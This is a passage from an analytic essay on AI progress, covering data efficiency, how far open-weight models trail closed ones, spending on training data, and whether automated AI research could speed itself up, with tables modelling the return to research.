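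The comparison is still a little unfair to models, because a frontier model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and some of the extra text goes toward breadth that no person has. Patel's evidence about skills added after pretraining is better. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but he says that AI companies use at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have.

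Even so, progress need not slow. As Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of uses, which nobody could do with a human trainee. Part of the inefficiency may also be a choice. Kim and colleagues got about five times as much from the same text by tuning their methods for scarce data, which developers had little reason to do while text was plentiful. But a fivefold gain is tiny beside a 100,000-fold gap, and Patel is right that no known adjustment comes close to closing it.

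### Why open models are only months behind

Patel's other evidence is how quickly competitors catch up. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Patel argues that competitors catch up through data, because they can collect a model's answers and train on them but can't see the details of how its developer trained it.

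If effective compute grows 15x a year, a four-month lag is a gap of about 2.5x. A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten months behind. If the developers of open models have that little compute, they must be making up the difference, and distillation is a likely way. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained on its models' outputs.

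The lag varies with the measure, however:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open and closed models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

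The cyber and furniture results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the Chinese comparison comes from another Epoch AI analysis. Even the overall figure is less certain than it seems. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers may tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on an online forum, describes a bias that can make the gap look larger. The essay measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. The first model to pass often had a lucky result, and if a benchmark tests more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances to get lucky.

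A short lag is also weak evidence that data drive progress at the frontier, because it shows only that the results are easy to copy, almost regardless of what produced them. A model's answers reflect everything that went into it, including its size, design and RL compute. If a company improved its model by spending ten times as much on RL, a competitor that distilled the model would catch up just as fast, even though the improvement came from compute.

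### Predictions about data and scale

Andrew Ho (no relation to Epoch AI's Anson Ho) left OpenAI after eight months because he thinks language models generalise poorly. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports his view that existing datasets barely cover most economically useful skills. He expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. He now sells such data, starting with biology, where he says even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at only about 30 percent of complex analyses.

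The forecast has no date, which makes it hard to test. Companies now spend billions a year on outside data. If they spent $5 billion this year and doubled that annually, cumulative spending would pass $100 billion in the fifth year, so the figure is plausible without any sudden change. Reaching that total would not prove Ho's point about generalisation, because companies would also spend that much if data were merely a good investment.

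Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, similarly argues, with only about 40 percent confidence, that models are becoming more specialised, improving at programming and mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. Some skills outside programming are clearly improving. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture test, for example, rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. But a rising index is poor evidence against Ho, because his complaint is mainly about work that is hard to grade, and people can build benchmarks only where they can grade the answers.

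Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own AI company, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in the AI publication Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. If he means that larger runs no longer help, the evidence is against him. The index kept rising at about 15 points a year between December 2025 and September 2026, and the Transformer article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

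Sutskever could instead mean that companies need new ideas to make good use of more compute. The index can't settle that, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the recent rise came from larger runs. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, claims that scaling language models will never be enough for human-level AI. He could be right even if the index rises steadily for several more years.

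AI companies report gains from every lever. Meta and Microsoft AI describe steady improvement from RL, Marin correctly forecast the results of larger pretraining runs, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment. These reports are good evidence that every lever still works, but they don't show that the gains will stay affordable, because with log-linear returns each equal gain needs a larger increase in compute than the last. OpenAI doesn't say how much each kind of work contributed, so its account fits both Patel's view and a forecast based on compute.

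### Whether AI research can speed itself up

All the forecasts above extend past growth rates, so they would be far too slow if AI systems took over AI research and improved each other. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Use may grow much faster than what the researchers achieve with the agents.

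Epoch AI's essay describes the number at the centre of the debate, the return to research, r. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research they can do. Each new doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next three take:

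| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and they depend on how fast efficiency has been growing. For example, if the total amount of research triples in a year and efficiency also triples, r is 1. If efficiency grows 10x instead, r is 2.1. But if half of that 10x growth, measured in logarithms, came from using existing methods in larger training runs, research accounts for only the other half, and r falls to about 1.05.

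Anson Ho therefore thinks a shortage of compute could seriously limit progress. An automated researcher might have a thousand good ideas, but some improvements show up only in large runs, and others look good in small tests and then fail at scale. He considers runaway progress less likely than he did before studying the question, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15 percent.

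Improvements in data might avoid this limit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that much past progress in pretraining data looks like something automated researchers could find by experiment. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that worked best. At the speed of Olmo 3's training, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs takes about 11 chip-hours, or $22 at $2 per chip-hour, so ten thousand runs would cost $220,000.

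This makes searching for better data cheap if small tests predict what happens in large models. Patel and Han's own caution about strict filtering for large models gives reason to doubt this. Repeating one test at 10²² FLOPs would cost about $22,000, so repeating ten thousand would cost about $220 million. Greenblatt's reply is convincing for the kind of filtering that worked over the past six years, but automated researchers would still need a lot of compute to confirm the results.

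They would also need data that nobody has collected. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that running large computing clusters, choosing good experiments and making chips all depend on experience that people have never written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting the recordings and learning to use them would take months, and the first attempt would fail. Delays like these could add several years to the process.

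Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, reports a similar limit in his work. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files, he needs experts in such attacks, and there are few to hire. Like other suppliers, he stands to profit if good tasks are scarce.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects automated researchers to overcome the shortage. AI research is a good place to start because programs can check much of the code, and the companies already employ the experts. He expects AI systems to then discover a way of learning that needs far less data, which is possible because people already learn that way. After that, a few human examples might be enough for each new field. Reed replies that automated researchers are likely to be bad at inventing fundamentally new methods.

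This disagreement is mainly about the gap that Patel describes. If AI systems can find a much more efficient way to learn before they run short of expert data, the shortage won't matter. If they need that data to become capable of finding one, the speed of progress will depend on people for longer. Current models' success in programming is better evidence for Davidson's first step than for his second, since a program can test code in seconds but can't quickly tell whether a new learning method will work in every field.

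Even with plentiful data and compute, a million automated researchers would not work a million times as fast as one. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress also depends on how well they can divide a problem, coordinate and combine the results. For example, if a fifth of a project's time goes to training runs that must happen one after another, adding researchers can't make the project more than five times as fast.
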